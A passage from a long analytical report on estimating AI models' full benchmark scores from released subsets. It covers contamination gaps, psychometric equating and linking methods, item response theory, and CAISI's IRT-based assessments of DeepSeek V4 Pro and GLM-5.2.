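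Released and withheld items can also differ in difficulty for reasons other than how they were drawn. MCP-Atlas tasks run on live servers whose contents change, so a task's reference answer can go out of date. Outsiders can report faults only in the public tasks. If the makers repaired more of those tasks as a result, every model would do better on them. This is speculation about MCP-Atlas, but any benchmark with a widely used public part has this risk.

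*Topic* matters when models have different strengths. The public tasks in *CWE-bench* cover 91 types of security weakness and the held-out tasks cover 126, with 185 types in total, so only 32 types are in both sets and 94 are only in the held-out set. The public score will understate the ability of an agent that is unusually good at some of those 94. SWE-Bench Pro has a similar difficulty, because its private startup problems come from a different kind of code than its public ones, and a lower score on them could be due to the code rather than to the problems being withheld.

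*Contamination* raises the released-set score only for models that saw the items. In MCP-Atlas, the gaps between released and withheld scores cluster by provider. Contamination could contribute to this, since a company's models often share training data. But they also share training methods and probably solve many of the same tasks, so their gaps would cluster to some extent even without contamination. Bandi and colleagues also had to connect to each provider's models through a different interface, which could add to the clustering.

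The gaps in the OpenAI group run from 7.0 to 9.6 points, and contamination is a less convincing explanation for the whole group because it includes o3 Pro. OpenAI released o3 Pro in June 2025, probably before the public tasks appeared. If so, the model could not have trained on them, and something else must account for its gap of at least 7 points. That other cause may also affect the newer OpenAI models.

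### Matched control sets

One way to separate these causes is to build a *matched control set*, a private set of items made to resemble the public ones as closely as possible. An early example is GSM1k, a private counterpart to a public benchmark of school arithmetic. According to a summary by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, several model families performed up to 13 percent worse on the private version. Harder problems should have lowered every family's score, so a drop in only some families is better evidence that those models had learned the public problems.

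Released and withheld items never match perfectly, so it helps to compare scores from models that cannot have seen either set. Suppose a model trained before the benchmark's release scores 62% on the released items and 58% on the withheld ones. The 4-point gap is a rough estimate of how much harder the withheld items are. If a newer model scores 80% and 68%, its gap is 12 points, 8 more than the older model's. Those 8 points could still reflect chance or topic rather than exposure to the released items, so a single older model is a weak control. Testing several older models would show how much the gap varies without exposure.

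*NitiBench+* follows this approach closely. Akarajaradwong and colleagues drew a test set of 500 questions, which they keep private, and then drew a public validation set of 498 in the same way. Each set has about 30 questions from each of 17 areas of law. Within each area, the two sets have the same proportions of cases whose law had since been amended, repealed or left unchanged. No question appears in both sets.

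They then ran 13 open-weight models on all the questions in three settings: from memory, with the relevant law provided, and with a search tool. Scores on the two sets differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most, or 0.5 and 1.6 points on a percentage scale, much less than the gaps in MCP-Atlas. The rank correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99. Every model's score on the test set was also within about 0.08 points of its score on the full 1,670 questions, although 30% of those are the test questions themselves.

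This is the best support among the five studies for a claim about score levels, but it is limited at the top of the leaderboard. With the search tool, none of the 13 models scored above 5, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 7.78. The leaderboard's strongest models took only the private test set, mostly with one answer per question. Third, fourth and fifth place are separated by 0.02 points, far less than the differences between the two sets, so the results for weaker models do not show that those three would keep their order on other questions.

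Akarajaradwong and colleagues say that a new model that scores much higher on the validation set than on the test set has seen the validation set. This claim is too strong, because a new model could have unusual strengths. But the first 13 models had only small gaps between the two scores, so a large gap would be suspicious. The published MCP-Atlas results include no such baseline, which is one reason their gaps are hard to interpret.

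GIM provides a baseline because all 820 problems were private when Patel and colleagues tested the models, so contamination cannot explain the differences between the public and private estimates. Variation between runs explains only part of them. Scaling the paper's single-run figures to the two sets suggests that this variation alone would produce a median difference of about 0.06 logits, compared with the 0.13 observed. The rest probably comes from differences in which problems suit each model.

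The baseline also shows a problem with the rule Patel and colleagues propose for detecting contamination. They plan to review any model whose public and private estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The leaderboard's 95% intervals, based on all 820 problems, are about ±0.05 logits. If the problems are about equally informative, twice the standard error of the difference is about 0.12 logits. The median difference was already 0.13, so by this rough calculation the rule would have flagged more than half of the configurations before anyone outside had seen any of the problems. A threshold near 0.45 logits, which only about one clean configuration in twenty exceeded, would raise far fewer false alarms. It would make sense to flag only models that do better on the public problems, because contamination does not lower a public score.

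### Indexes with a large private share

The same difficulties arise when a publisher combines several benchmarks into one index. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, publishes one such index, the Intelligence Index. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, 60% of version 5 is based on private test sets or held-out answers. Developers cannot see the questions in a private test set, but when only the answers are held out, they can study the questions and work out answers to train on.

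A model that was not contaminated may still fall when a new edition of an index withholds more items, because the edition may also change the tests and how much each one counts. Suppose model A scores 80% on coding and 60% on science, while model B scores 60% and 78%. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 69. If science counts for 60% of the index, B leads by 70.8 to 68, even though neither model's score on either test has changed.

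The publisher would have to keep the weights fixed, replace a public test with a matched private one, and run the same models on both to isolate the effect of privacy. It would also need models that had not seen the public test to show whether the private test was harder.

### Using measured gaps to narrow the bounds

The previous section assumed, as an example, that model A's score on 40 withheld tasks was within 15 points of its score on 160 released ones. A gap of more than 15 points is possible, even though no model in MCP-Atlas or CWE-bench had one above 9.6, because those benchmarks withhold 500 and 150 tasks, and a score on 40 tasks is noisier. If the makers chose the 40 at random, the gap would have a standard error of about 8.7 points from chance alone and would exceed 15 points about one time in twelve. Even so, a 15-point gap would put the full-suite score only 3 points away from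 the released score.

Measured gaps are more useful for judging a lead. If g is a model's released-set score minus its score on the withheld items, then A's lead over B on the full suite is

d − w × (g_A − g_B)

where d is A's lead on the released items and w is the withheld share. The order can change only if A's gap is larger than B's by more than d/w. A gap that both models share has no effect.

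In *CWE-bench*, the largest difference between two agents' gaps is 14.1 points, between Hy4 Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro. With 60% of the tasks withheld, an agent that leads by more than 8.5 points on the public tasks would still lead on the full set despite a difference that large. The worst-case rule could not guarantee the order at any lead. For MCP-Atlas, the reported range allows a difference of at most 10.4 points, so with half the tasks withheld the corresponding lead is 5.2 points. A new model could have a more extreme gap than any tested, so these thresholds are only rules of thumb.

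How closely the scores agree also depends on why the items were withheld. The makers of all five benchmarks withheld items to prevent contamination, which gives them a reason to keep the released and withheld parts alike. None of them withheld the most dangerous items, which are likely to be concentrated in certain topics. On *CWE-bench*, GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth overall but has the outright lead in three of the ten classes of weakness, as many as Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first overall. Withholding a few whole classes could therefore change which agent appears to be best. Before a rule like this could be applied to a suite with hazardous items withheld, someone would have to run several models on those items and publish the gaps between their released and withheld scores.

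## Linking scores through shared items or shared test-takers

Evaluators who have run several models on the withheld items can use the results to convert a released-set score into an estimate of the full-suite score. Educational testers have worked on this kind of conversion for about a century, because candidates who sit a test on different dates can't safely be given the same questions. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the practice to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. Its makers assigned questions at random to several versions to prevent cheating, checked which versions were about equally hard, and treated scores on those versions as interchangeable.

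When versions differ in difficulty, their scores must be converted before they can be compared. *Linking* is any statistical method that relates scores from different sets of items. *Equating*, the strictest kind, makes scores from two tests interchangeable. In *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) call equating essential for any programme that keeps producing new editions and expects scores to keep their meaning.

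### The two designs

If one group averages 60% on one test and another group averages 50% on a second, the second test may be harder or the second group may be weaker. To tell these explanations apart, testers need the two results to have something in common, such as shared items or shared test-takers.

In the *single-group design*, the same test-takers sit both tests, so any difference in averages comes from the tests. This is harder with people, who get tired, may get hints for the second test from the first, and may sit the two tests months apart. A language model that starts each item in a fresh session has none of these problems. An evaluator can even run a 2024 model on tasks written in 2026, if the developer still offers the model. Anyone who runs models on a complete suite already has single-group data, because each of these *reference models* has both a released-set score and a full-suite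 score.

In the *anchor design*, different groups take different tests, but both groups also answer a shared set of *anchor items*. Suppose a benchmark has an old and a new edition, plus some anchor tasks that count towards neither score:

| Group | Anchor tasks | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 50% | 55% | not run |
| Newer models | 58% | not run | 60% |

The newer models scored 8 points higher on the anchor tasks. If a one-point difference on those tasks corresponds to a one-point difference on the test, the newer models would have averaged 63% on the old edition. They averaged 60% on the new one, so the new edition is 3 points harder, and the evaluator adds 3 points to every score on it.

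Linking through shared items only works if those items, the anchor, resemble the tests. Moses recommends an anchor with similar content and average difficulty, and repeats a long-standing rule that it should have at least 20 items or 20% of the test's length. A hazardous suite may not meet the requirement for similar content and difficulty, because the items that are safe to share can't represent the dangerous ones.

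Testing programmes also use a third design, in which they give each test to a random half of a large group. There are too few AI models for random halves to be reliably similar.

### Conditions for equating

Moses lists six requirements for equating, which testers treat as ideals that real tests only approach:

- *Same construct*: both tests measure the same ability.
- *Same conditions*: instructions, timing, aids and scoring are the same. For AI agents this includes the scaffold.
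- *Equal and high reliability*: luck plays an equally small part in both scores.
- *Equity*: test-takers of any given ability have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- *Population invariance*: the conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers supplied the data.
- *Symmetry*: converting a score to the other test's scale and back returns the original score.

A released set usually fails the reliability condition because it has fewer items than the full suite. This also undermines equity. *Technical Aspects of Links*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's report *Uncommon Measures* (1999), repeats a piece of testers' lore that people who expect to do badly should pick the less reliable test, since it gives them a better chance of getting a high score by luck. The developer of a weak model has the same reason to prefer a small released set.

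Population invariance is a more serious problem. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that a link between tests that are not equatable may differ between groups of test-takers, and they propose measures of how much it differs. The MCP-Atlas results suggest that AI suites have this problem, because the gap between public and private scores was more than twice as large for OpenAI's models as for open-source ones. A conversion based only on the open-source models would subtract 1.9 points from a public score, half their average gap, to estimate the full-suite score. The correct adjustment for OpenAI's models is 4.2 points, so the conversion would overestimate their full-suite scores by 2.3 points.

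When these conditions fail, the National Research Council distinguishes three weaker kinds of link that remain possible. *Calibration* relates tests that share a framework but differ in length or other specifications, such as a short screening test and its long form. *Projection* predicts scores on one test from scores on another, without assuming that they measure the same thing. *Moderation* matches score distributions, or experts' judgements of them, from tests that differ in content and were taken by different groups. It supports only very general comparisons. Even a good conversion from a released set to its full suite is calibration or projection. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, cautions against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable.

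### A worked example

Suppose the holder of a suite has run a set of reference models on every item. Their released-set scores have a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Their full-suite scores have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, so the withheld items are harder and spread the models out more. The two scores correlate at 0.9. A new model scores 70% on the released items. Three common methods give three estimates of its full-suite score:

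| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean equating | 70 − (62 − 50) | 58% | What if every model loses the same number of points? |
| Linear equating | 50 + (15/12) × (70 − 62) | 60% | Which full-suite score is equally far above average, in standard deviations? |
| Regression | 50 + 0.9 × (15/12) × (70 − 62) | 59% | What do models with this released-set score get on the full suite, on average? |

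The new model is 8 points above the released-set average. *Mean equating* assumes it will also be 8 points above the full-suite average. *Linear equating* allows for the wider spread of full-suite scores, so 8 points on the released items become 10 on the full suite. *Regression* multiplies those 10 points by the correlation between the two scores, because some of the model's lead probably comes from luck or from strengths that matter only on the released items, and that part won't carry over.

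The regression estimate falls between the other two only because of the values in this example. If the correlation were 0.8, regression would give 58%, the same as mean equating. If the correlation were zero, it would give 50% for every model, because scores on the released items would not help predict scores on the full suite.

Regression is the best way to predict this model's full-suite score, as long as the model resembles the reference models. But it isn't symmetric. Linear equating converts 70% to 60% and 60% back to 70%, whereas regression converts 70% to 59%, and regressing in the other direction converts 59% to about 68.5%. Regression also pulls estimates towards the average, so the predicted full-suite scores have a standard deviation of 13.5 points instead of 15. On a leaderboard that mixes predicted and measured scores, the predicted ones would be too close to the average. Testers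 who want interchangeable scores therefore use mean or linear equating, or a method that matches the whole distribution, and keep regression for prediction.

The choice of method matters less here than the error in each estimate. With a correlation of 0.9, full-suite scores scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 6.5 points. A 95% interval for the new model's full-suite score runs from about 46% to 72%, whereas the three methods' estimates differ by only 2 points.

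Moses reports a rule of thumb that different tests should be linked only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or more. At that level, using regression to predict one score from the other halves the uncertainty compared with guessing the average for everyone. The example meets this threshold, but a typical error of 6.5 points would still be too large to distinguish most adjacent models on a leaderboard.

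The 0.9 correlation is also inflated because the released items are part of the full suite. If 40% of the items are withheld, these figures imply a correlation of only about 0.69 between scores on the released and withheld items.

### How NAEP, TIMSS and PISA use partial and secret item sets

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils in reading, mathematics and other subjects. Its pool of items is far larger than one pupil could finish, so each pupil answers only a small part of it. This is too little for a dependable individual score, so NAEP reports results for groups, such as a state's eighth-graders, whose members together cover the pool. Yamamoto and Mazzeo (1992) explain in *Item Response Theory Scale Linking in NAEP* that to compare groups that took different forms, analysts have to put the items' estimated properties on a common scale.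 They do this with item response theory, the subject of the next section.

A similar design could track the average ability of a group of models, such as all open-weight models released in a year, without running every model on every item. It would be less useful for comparing one particular model with its closest rival.

The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) and the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) test pupils in many countries every few years. Their organisers publish some items to show readers what the tests are like, and keep others secret so they can reuse them in later rounds. The reused items serve as the anchor. If a country's pupils do better on them than its pupils did in the previous round, the improvement can't come from easier questions.

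Testing conditions have to stay the same too. NAEP changed several details of its 1984 reading assessment for 1986, and the 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. According to the National Research Council, later studies traced the drop to very small effects that mattered only in combination. AI evaluators face the same problem when they change a model's scaffold.

TIMSS and PISA link their rounds through items they keep secret. Someone who has only the public part of an AI suite has to link through the public items, which are the most exposed to contamination.

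### The findings of *Uncommon Measures*

In 1997 the US Congress asked the National Research Council whether statistical links could make scores from existing state and commercial tests comparable with each other and with NAEP. Opponents of a proposed national test had suggested this as an alternative. In the National Research Council's *Executive Summary*, the committee concluded that it was not feasible to put the full array of tests on a single scale or to report individual pupils' scores from those tests on the NAEP scale. Linking a smaller set of tests was little more feasible unless the tests were very similar. The committee noted that a link can often be calculated even when it is misleading because the tests differ in content, format, margin of error, use or consequences.

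The earlier studies that the National Research Council reviewed show how such links fail. One used 1990 data to link four states' tests to NAEP, then applied the conversion to 1992 results. The conversion estimated state averages adequately but was off by about 0.3 standard deviations at the low end of the scale. Links could work well for groups, as in Minnesota, where a link between NAEP and TIMSS predicted the share of pupils in the international top 10% and top half to within 2 to 5 percentage points.

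Individual scores were harder to link. In another study of four states, the 95% interval for a pupil's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide, too imprecise for reporting individual results. The interval in the worked example is 1.7 standard deviations wide, even with a correlation of 0.9. Narrowing it to one standard deviation would require a correlation of about 0.97.

These studies mostly linked tests from different publishers. But the released and withheld parts of an AI suite usually have the same makers, format and grader, and the released items count towards the full-suite score. The committee's findings are therefore a stronger warning against converting one benchmark's score into another's than against estimating a full-suite score. They still apply when a suite's makers withheld the hazardous items, because those items probably differ in content from the released ones.

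### Few reference models

School testing programmes can base a link on thousands of pupils. In the closest AI equivalent, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used results from more than 3,000 models on a public leaderboard. They split each benchmark's items into subsets and estimated item difficulty separately in each one. Because every model had answered every item, they could use the shared models to put the subsets on one scale. Suites with withheld items have results from far fewer models, at most a few dozen in the studies described earlier.

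With few reference models, the conversion is uncertain. The 95% interval of about ±13 points in the worked example assumes that the means, standard deviations and correlation are known exactly. If they are estimated from ten reference models, the usual regression formula gives about ±16 points, and with five it gives about ±24. Ten models are also too few to establish that the correlation passes the 0.866 rule, because an observed correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.62 to 0.98.

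Adding models from the same few developers helps less than adding unrelated ones, because related models tend to share strengths. Adding more models also doesn't fix a conversion that differs between groups. The National Research Council gives the example of a link developed in one state and applied in another with a different curriculum. The resulting bias affects every pupil, so testing more pupils doesn't reduce it.

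### New models beyond the reference range

The model people most want to place is often stronger than every reference model, and the three methods' estimates differ more as scores move away from the average. For a released-set score of 86%, mean equating gives 74%, regression gives 77% and linear equating gives 80%. The reference data can't show which is right if no reference model scored that high. Mean equating has the obvious fault that it can't give any model an estimate above 88%, which is its estimate for a perfect released-set score.

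The published *CWE-bench* scores allow a small test. Suppose only the seven lowest-scoring agents on the public tasks had been available as reference models. Conversions based on those seven can predict the full-suite scores of the four strongest agents, which are already known:

| Method | Average size of error | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Public score, unconverted | 1.2 points | Mixed |
| Mean equating | 1.3 points | Mixed |
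| Linear equating | 1.8 points | Mostly too low |
| Regression | 2.8 points | Too low for all four |

Regression did worst because it pulls estimates towards the average of the reference models, and these four agents were much better than that average. The unconverted score did well because the public and held-out tasks happened to be about equally hard, so there was little to correct. Four agents on one benchmark can't settle which method is best. But they show how regression can underrate a new model that is stronger than its references, which is a worse error than overrating it when the suite measures dangerous abilities.

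Li and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that their item estimates transferred reasonably well to newer models and to model families left out of the original estimates. However, their reference set was much larger and included models across a wide range of ability. For a small suite, the practical remedy is to keep adding the strongest available models to the reference set.

### Anchor items that leak

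In the earlier example, the newer models' 8-point advantage on the anchor tasks led the evaluator to add 3 points to every score on the new edition. Suppose 5 of those 8 points arose because some of the newer models had seen the anchor tasks in training. The newer models are then only 3 points better, and would have averaged 58% on the old edition. They averaged 60% on the new one, so the new edition is 2 points easier, and the evaluator should have subtracted 2 points. Every converted score is therefore 5 points too high, including the scores of models that never saw the anchor tasks.

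Contamination causes less error in the single-group design if the reference models have not seen the items, because it then distorts only the estimates for the models that have. In the worked example, suppose exposure added 5 points to the new model's released-set score. Regression would raise its estimated full-suite score by 5.6 points, but its actual full-suite score would rise by only 3, because 40% of the suite is withheld and the model would do no better on those items.

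The same problem develops more slowly in school testing. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council suggests that teaching had moved closer to what the state tests measured, which made those tests easier for each new cohort. A link between state and NAEP scores based on the early years would therefore overstate later pupils' NAEP scores.

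Evaluators can look for leaked anchors by checking each one for *differential item functioning*, where an item is harder or easier for one group of models than for another of equal overall ability. If newer models do unexpectedly well on three of 40 anchor tasks, evaluators can drop those three and recalculate the link. This doesn't work if most anchors have leaked, because the models' overall ability then looks higher too and the leaked items no longer stand out.

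Linking a new edition to several old ones can also reveal a leak in one anchor set, because the conversion based on that set would disagree with the others. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four earlier ones. The holder of an AI suite can also use withheld items as the anchor, as TIMSS and PISA do, so that the link between editions doesn't depend on tasks developers can download.

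## Estimating scores on withheld items with item response theory

*Item response theory* (IRT) works with individual items, whereas mean equating, linear equating and regression convert one total score into another. IRT gives each item a difficulty and each model an ability on the same scale, and uses those two numbers to predict the chance that the model gets the item right. If evaluators know how difficult the withheld items are, they can predict a model's score on those items without running it on them.

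### The one-parameter model

The simplest version of IRT is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and each extra unit of ability (a *logit*) multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

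Suppose a model has an ability of 0.5, and the makers of a five-item suite withhold two of the harder items:

| Item | Difficulty δ | θ − δ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Released 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Released 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Withheld 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Withheld 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 18% |

The expected score on the three released items is the average of the first three chances, 61%. It is 28% on the two withheld items and 48% on all five. The released-set score would overstate the full-suite score by 13 points.

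The evaluator estimates a model's ability from its score on the released items. If the model scores 61% on them, the best-fitting ability is about 0.5, which gives a predicted score of 28% on the withheld items. The evaluator then estimates the full-suite score by combining the actual results on the released items with the predicted results on the withheld ones.

The size of the correction depends on the model's ability. A weak model with θ = −1 would be expected to score 30% on the released items and 21% on the full suite, while a very strong model with θ = 4 would be expected to score 98% and 95%. Mean equating would subtract the same number of points from both models' scores.

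Five items are far too few for a real estimate. With 100 tasks in place of each item, the 300 released tasks would give an ability estimate with a standard error of about 0.13 logits, and the estimated full-suite score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, even with 40% of the suite withheld. These figures hold only if the difficulties are exactly right and the same ability determines the model's results on the released and withheld tasks.

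The two-parameter model (2PL) adds *discrimination*, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability: σ(a(θ − δ)). The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a *guessing* parameter, c, the chance that a very weak model gets the item right: c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − δ)).

Under the one-parameter model, two AI systems that get the same number of released items right receive the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. Predicting the withheld results therefore cannot change the ranking of systems that took the same released items. Adding a discrimination parameter for each item can change the ranking, because the ability estimate then also depends on which items a system solved.

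### Publishing difficulties without the questions

Someone with access to the withheld items has to *calibrate* them, which means estimating their difficulties from results. They run a set of reference models on the whole suite and estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. They can then publish a table that lists each withheld item's number and difficulty, but not its question, answer or topic. An outsider runs a new model on the released items, estimates its ability from its results and those items' difficulties, and uses the table to predict its score on the withheld items.

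The difficulties of released and withheld items must be on the same scale, and that scale has no natural zero. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) explains that adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the fit unchanged. A withheld item's difficulty of 2 therefore can't be used with released difficulties from an unrelated fit.

The reference models should also cover a wide range of ability. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes one way to choose them, which is to rank the candidates, divide the ranking into roughly equal intervals, take one model from each, and add a few from the top and bottom. Models at the top are especially important for hard items. If every reference model fails an item, the results show that it is hard, but not whether its difficulty is one logit or five above the strongest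 model's ability. Fitting software may still produce a difficulty estimate, but it depends heavily on the software's settings. If a hazardous suite has many such items, predictions for the next, stronger model are little better than guesses.

*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) describes a line of work that uses a question's text to predict how models will do on it, as an alternative to running them on every item. The holder of a secret suite could run such a predictor privately and publish the predicted difficulties, though these would presumably be less reliable than measured ones.

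Publishing the full table of which reference model solved which numbered item would be more useful. Outsiders could then fit the item response model themselves and look for faulty answer keys without seeing the questions. Land and Bikel tested a method that needs only such a table and flags items where stronger models are less likely to match the official answer. In results from 114 models, 95% of the 200 items it flagged most strongly were mislabelled, judging by reference labels that an AI model had compiled. Faulty keys matter for prediction because the one-parameter model treats the affected items as very difficult, and so predicts that a strong enough AI model will match the key.

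### CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses this approach to combine benchmarks. For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) fitted the one-parameter model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, treating each benchmark task as an item. It chose this version for its simplicity and predictive performance.

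CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It reported the resulting abilities on an Elo scale, like the one for chess ratings, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
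| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

On this scale, a model 200 points above another has about three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives it about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

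The weights affect the size of the gap. CAISI shows individual results for nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, where both models score above 95%. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 14 percentage points on a simple average of the nine, and by 20 when each domain counts equally. CAISI's weights similarly reduce the influence of the mathematics results, although its score is not an average of percentages. Equal domain weights are reasonable, since otherwise a domain would count for more just because it had more benchmarks, but they also give a fifth of the weight to a domain with only one or two.

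CAISI reports a score of 32% for DeepSeek on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security challenges, and marks it as imputed with IRT from a subset of the tasks. The tasks that DeepSeek attempted correspond to the released items in the worked example, and the rest correspond to the withheld ones.

CAISI does not say how many tasks DeepSeek attempted or how they were chosen. If they were chosen at random, the plain success rate on those tasks would also have been a fair estimate. IRT is more useful if the tasks were unusually easy or hard, because it can adjust for their difficulty.

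It is also unclear which ability estimate the prediction used. An estimate from all five domains would include DeepSeek's strong mathematics results, which may be weak evidence of its cyber skills. An estimate from the cyber tasks alone would avoid this problem but be less precise.

In the same table, GPT-5.4 mini also scores 32% on this benchmark, but its score is not marked as imputed. The imputed 32% has an extra source of error.

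CAISI's table has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini, though it lists 79% for GPT-5.5, 63% for Opus 4.6 and 46% for DeepSeek. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, and CAISI used its semi-private set. The only explanation for the missing score is in the section on costs, where CAISI says it excluded the benchmark because of technical issues with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

CAISI does not say how it treated the missing tasks when estimating GPT-5.4 mini's ability. It could have left them out, counted them as failures or filled in predicted results. It almost certainly did not count them as failures. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek scored within 7 percentage points of each other on all eight other benchmarks in the table, so a zero in abstract reasoning would probably have put GPT-5.4 mini much further behind DeepSeek than 51 points. GPT-5.4 mini's wider confidence interval also suggests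 that CAISI left the tasks out.

That would be a sensible choice, because IRT can estimate ability from whichever items a model attempted. But GPT-5.4 mini's score of 749 would then be based mostly or entirely on four domains, while DeepSeek's 800 is based on five. Given CAISI's reported intervals, the 51-point difference is just short of statistical significance if the errors in the two scores are independent.

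### The dispute over non-public benchmarks

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points on three benchmarks and by 4 on the other six:

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 32% (imputed) | 39 |
| PortBench | Non-public | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set | Non-public | 79% | 46% | 33 |
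| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Three mathematics benchmarks, average | Public | 98% | 96% | 2 |

Given this pattern, a critic could object that much of DeepSeek's deficit comes from tests that outsiders cannot run. The evaluator, CAISI, is also a US government body judging a Chinese competitor. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's results with those of an independent index.

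The objection is fair for PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI-2, so at least one organisation other than CAISI could check that result. CTF-Archive-Diamond has the largest gap, and CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 describes that benchmark as public. Secrecy therefore cannot explain all of the large gaps, although the CTF-Archive-Diamond gap depends on an imputed score.

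CAISI responds that it committed to its suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, it did not pick PortBench after seeing DeepSeek do badly on it. But a suite fixed in advance may still not be a balanced sample of what models can do, and readers have only CAISI's word that the suite was fixed in advance.

Some of the difference between the public and non-public results arises because the mathematics benchmarks are too easy to separate these models, since neither can score above 100%. That does not explain the result on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI later measured 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, well above GPT-5.5's 81%. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 7 points there and by 34 on PortBench, which is in the same domain. DeepSeek may have trained on public problems or close variants of them. It may also be worse at rewriting tools in another language, as PortBench requires,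 than at fixing bugs. Separating these explanations would require a private set of bug-fixing problems that closely matched the public ones.

The Decoder compares the trend in CAISI's chart, where the gap between US and Chinese models widens, with the trend in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it stays roughly constant. The two use different tests and weights, but a difference in scale alone could also produce such a disagreement. Suppose one model leads another by 50% to 40%, and their successors score 90% and 80%. The gap is 10 points both times, but in logits it doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, because going from 80% to 90% takes a larger proportional change in the odds than going from 40% to 50%. A constant gap in percentages can therefore be a widening one on CAISI's scale, though this does not show that the scale caused the disagreement here.

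### The method in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluates another Chinese open-weight model. It uses the same one-parameter model, described in appendix A4. The overall fit again covers 35 AI models, this time on 15 benchmarks. CAISI fitted cyber ability separately.

The report lists nine current benchmarks and six older ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The older benchmarks presumably help place earlier models on the same scale. ARC-AGI-2 is no longer in the suite. Because the benchmarks changed, a score from the July fit may not be comparable with one from May.

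CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 (February 2026). If the cyber tasks had been withheld, a prediction of its cyber score from its overall ability would probably have been too low.

The report also repeats DeepSeek's imputed cyber score of 32. Every measured score on that benchmark has a standard error, between 2.7 and 3.0 points, but the imputed score has none. Imputed scores should usually have larger errors than measured ones, so readers need a standard error most for this score.

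GLM-5.2's results resemble DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. The gap in May is therefore less likely to have been a fluke of one test run. The cause could still be either contamination or a difference between the tasks, because the two benchmarks are the same as before.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute faced the same problem of incomplete testing with another model, Kimi K3, because its hosting setup limited them to a selection of cyber evaluations. They again used IRT to combine the results.

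### Linking separate fits through shared models

CAISI could fit all its items jointly because it held all the results. If one organisation holds the released items and another holds the withheld ones, each can fit its own items and link the two scales through AI models that both have tested. Li and colleagues link subsets of items this way in ATLAS, a system for testing language models with few items, because fitting the three-parameter model to a whole benchmark at once would take too long.

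Each fit has its own zero and unit, but the same models appear in all of them. Suppose the shared models have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the released fit, and an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the withheld fit. Subtracting 0.4 from a withheld item's difficulty and dividing by 0.8 puts it on the released scale, so a difficulty of 1.2 becomes 1.0. The two organisations need to exchange only the names and estimated abilities of the shared models, not the items.

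ATLAS then chooses items to suit each model's estimated ability and predicts the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark. The table compares its average error with that from 100 items drawn at random:

| Benchmark | Items ATLAS used | Average error, ATLAS | Average error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
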